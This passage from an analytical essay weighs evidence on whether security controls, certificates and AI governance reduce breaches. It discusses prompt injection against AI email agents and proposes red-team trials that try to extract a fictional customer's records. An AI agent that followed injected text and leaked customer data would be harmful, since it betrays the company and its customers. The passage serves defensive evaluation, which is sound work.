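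Other surveys are harder to interpret. RegTech Analyst's *Why AI governance is now a top security priority* reports that 41% of organisations in the Cyber 60 survey of security chiefs had seen prompt injection or jailbreak attempts. It also reports that 75% had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident. It gives neither the sample size nor the method. The 41% figure counts attempts whether or not they succeeded, and a company that looks for attempts will find more of them. ISACA's much larger poll asked professionals what they knew about their employers, so it cannot connect governance with incidents either.

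### Why the missing comparison matters

To test whether poor governance causes breaches, a researcher needs to compare figures such as 68% and 92% with the share of organisations without a breach that lacked the same policies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies suffer a breach in a year, and 68 of those 100 had no finished AI policy. That is evidence of a link only if fewer than 68% of the other 900 companies also lacked a finished policy.

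| Share of the 900 unbreached companies without a policy | Breach rate without a policy | Breach rate with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.1% | 6.6% |
| 68% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 15.1% |

In the first row, organisations with a policy have half the breach rate of those without one. In the second, the two rates are the same, and in the third, organisations with a policy have the higher rate. A report that covers only breached organisations cannot distinguish between these cases.

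The access-control figure allows a partial comparison, because ComplexDiscovery reports that 40% of all the breached organisations applied access controls to their AI models and data. If both questions meant the same thing, about 116 of the 126 organisations with an AI incident lacked such controls, as did 361 of all 602 breached organisations. On that assumption, about 32% of the organisations without controls had an AI incident, compared with 4% of those with them.

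That large difference may not be real. The 92% refers to "proper" controls, and an organisation that has just suffered a breach is likely to decide that its controls were not proper. The organisations in the comparison had also all suffered some kind of breach, so they may not resemble companies that had none.

Certifiers sometimes make the opposite mistake. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* recommends certification under ISO 27001, the main standard for managing information security, because no certified companies appeared in a list of big breaches. But if only 1% of comparable companies were certified and certification had no effect, there would still be about a 90% chance that a list of ten breaches included none of them.

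### Stronger evidence from ordinary cyber security

Companies often buy security after an attack, which can make useful controls look harmful. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) covered 521 businesses and 273 charities in 2025, many of which had been followed for several years. Organisations that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to have improved their basic controls by the next interview. A single survey taken after those improvements would find better controls at the organisations with worse histories.

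Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020–21. They analysed 993 firms that knew of a security directive issued in 2017. In the raw data, firms with more controls reported more incidents. The team then used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many controls a firm has but should not affect incidents in any other way. The variable they chose was whether the firm said it had fully implemented the directive.

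With this method, more controls were associated with fewer incidents. For the firms at highest risk, adopting six basic measures, such as software updates and two-factor authentication, cut the estimated chance of an incident within a year from 80% to 42%.

The size of that effect is doubtful. Firms that had fully implemented the directive had an average of 15.8 of the 20 controls in the survey, while the others had 14.7. Gandal and colleagues adjust for size and industry and attribute the remaining difference in incidents between the two groups to this gap of roughly one control. But they also treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and a vigilant firm may also train its staff better or configure its systems more carefully. The incidents also include attempted attacks that a firm had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported harm.

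The timing of security investment also matters in hospitals. Gandal and colleagues cite one study in which American hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches, and another in which hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to have one later.

Insurers' claims data come closer to measuring harm, because a claim usually involves a loss. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies of security controls, 11 of them from industry. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off features they did not need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Those that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, were only 1.44 times less likely to do so, although a Microsoft study found that it reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%.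 The review suggests that organisations may lose much of the benefit by applying the control inconsistently, and concludes that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one.

None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and careful companies differ from careless ones in many ways. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not help restore lost files, so the difference is probably because organisations that use it are better run.

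There is less evidence about governance itself. The review cites IBM's 2023 breach study, which ranked 26 factors by their association with the cost of a breach. Having an incident response team ranked fifth, board oversight 16th and appointing a security chief 18th. All three were associated with lower costs, but the study did not measure whether they made a breach less likely.

### What certificates show

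Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for five basic controls, including firewalls, user access and security updates. Its supporters rely on insurance data, and the reported benefit has grown. NCSC (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to claim. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (DSIT, 2024), produced for the British technology ministry, found that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister put the reduction at 92% and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

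The figures do not prove that, because companies choose whether to apply. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than 5 million that could. Such a small group may well have been more careful than the rest before applying. Comparing companies with the same insurance policy removes some differences between them, but not any difference in how careful they already were.

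DSIT's evaluation surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It did not try to count the attacks prevented, because attacks may be infrequent and companies may not disclose them. Most organisations in both groups were confident in their security, so confidence is weak evidence that a scheme works.

The evidence for ISO 27001 is weaker still. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators that found mixed effects on technical security. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found that ISO 27001 certification was associated with lower share returns than expected, but investors might have been reacting to the cost, so we can infer little about breaches from this result. More usefully, DSIT's survey included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them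 said they met only some of the five basic controls.

### How far this carries over to AI agents

The finding on hardening probably applies best to prompt injection. Removing tools and records that an agent does not need resembles switching off unnecessary features, since both leave an attacker with less to use. Fast patching, the second most effective measure in the 2024 review, helps with flaws in the software around a model but cannot eliminate the model's tendency to follow injected text.

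Ordinary security also addresses much of the risk to AI systems. In IBM's 2026 report, the most common causes of breaches involving AI were compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). A company with good basic security should therefore avoid some of these breaches without a separate AI programme.

The sizes of these effects do not apply to prompt injection. The Israeli survey and most of the claims data predate the widespread use of AI agents, and an insurer's questionnaire about passwords cannot show whether limiting an agent's tool calls would have stopped a prompt injection attack sent by email.

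### Paperwork, or harm that nobody records?

Sceptics can argue that some companies adopt security frameworks mainly for reasons other than reducing risk. In DSIT's survey, 35% of Cyber Essentials holders said they first obtained it mainly because government contracts required it, the most common main reason given. Gandal and colleagues cite interviews with executives who based their spending on compliance frameworks and learned only haphazardly which investments worked. A company that treats AI governance this way could approve a policy and appoint a committee without changing what the email assistant can access.

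Defenders of governance can answer that statistics omit the incidents it prevents, such as a leak that might have happened if the data owner had agreed to connect the assistant to the whole customer database. Good governance can also increase the number of recorded attacks, because a company that reads its logs will find attacks that a careless one misses. For this reason, the UK's longitudinal survey treats organisations with no reported incidents as having an unknown ability to respond to one.

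Anyone who wants to keep a committee can claim that it prevented incidents nobody recorded, but a company can test part of that claim. The security team can build a copy of the assistant with the access that customer service originally requested, fill it with fictional records, and run the same attacks on the copy and the live system. If the attacks obtain thousands of records from the copy and none from the live assistant, refusing that access made a measurable difference. If both systems give the same result, either the refusal was never implemented in the software or it did not matter for those attacks. The test cannot show how many real attackers would have tried.

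### A study that could decide

A randomised trial could separate the two explanations. It would need about 600 companies that use an AI agent to answer customers' email, split into three groups. The first would carry on as before for a year. The second would adopt a written AI policy with named risk owners. The third would adopt the same policy, run the five-step loop and use the results to change permissions. The first two groups would get the full programme afterwards.

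Each company would add a fictional customer to its database. Outside testers would try to obtain that customer's details by email, spending the same effort on each company without knowing which group it was in. The main result would be the share of companies where they succeeded. The researchers would also measure how much genuine work the agents completed, since a company could otherwise do well by switching its agent off.

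If the testers succeeded equally often in the first two groups but less often in the third, the loop would be reducing the risk and the policy alone would not. Equal success rates in all three groups would be evidence against the whole programme, at least over one year. If the testers also succeeded less often in the second group than in the first, written policies would be more effective than sceptics think.

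With 200 companies in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the testers' success rate from 20% of companies to 10%. In data cited by the 2024 review, the insurer At-Bay recorded claims from only 0.12% of organisations, so a trial that relied on real insurance claims would need about 39,000 companies in each group to detect a halving of that rate.

The trial would still depend on testers attacking roughly as criminals do, and companies that volunteer might be unusually willing to change. Researchers could check for the second problem by comparing the volunteers with companies outside the trial. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, comparing over several years firms hit by ransomware with similar firms that were not. An insurer could do the same for AI agents if it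 recorded what each customer's agents could access before any claim and the dates of later changes.
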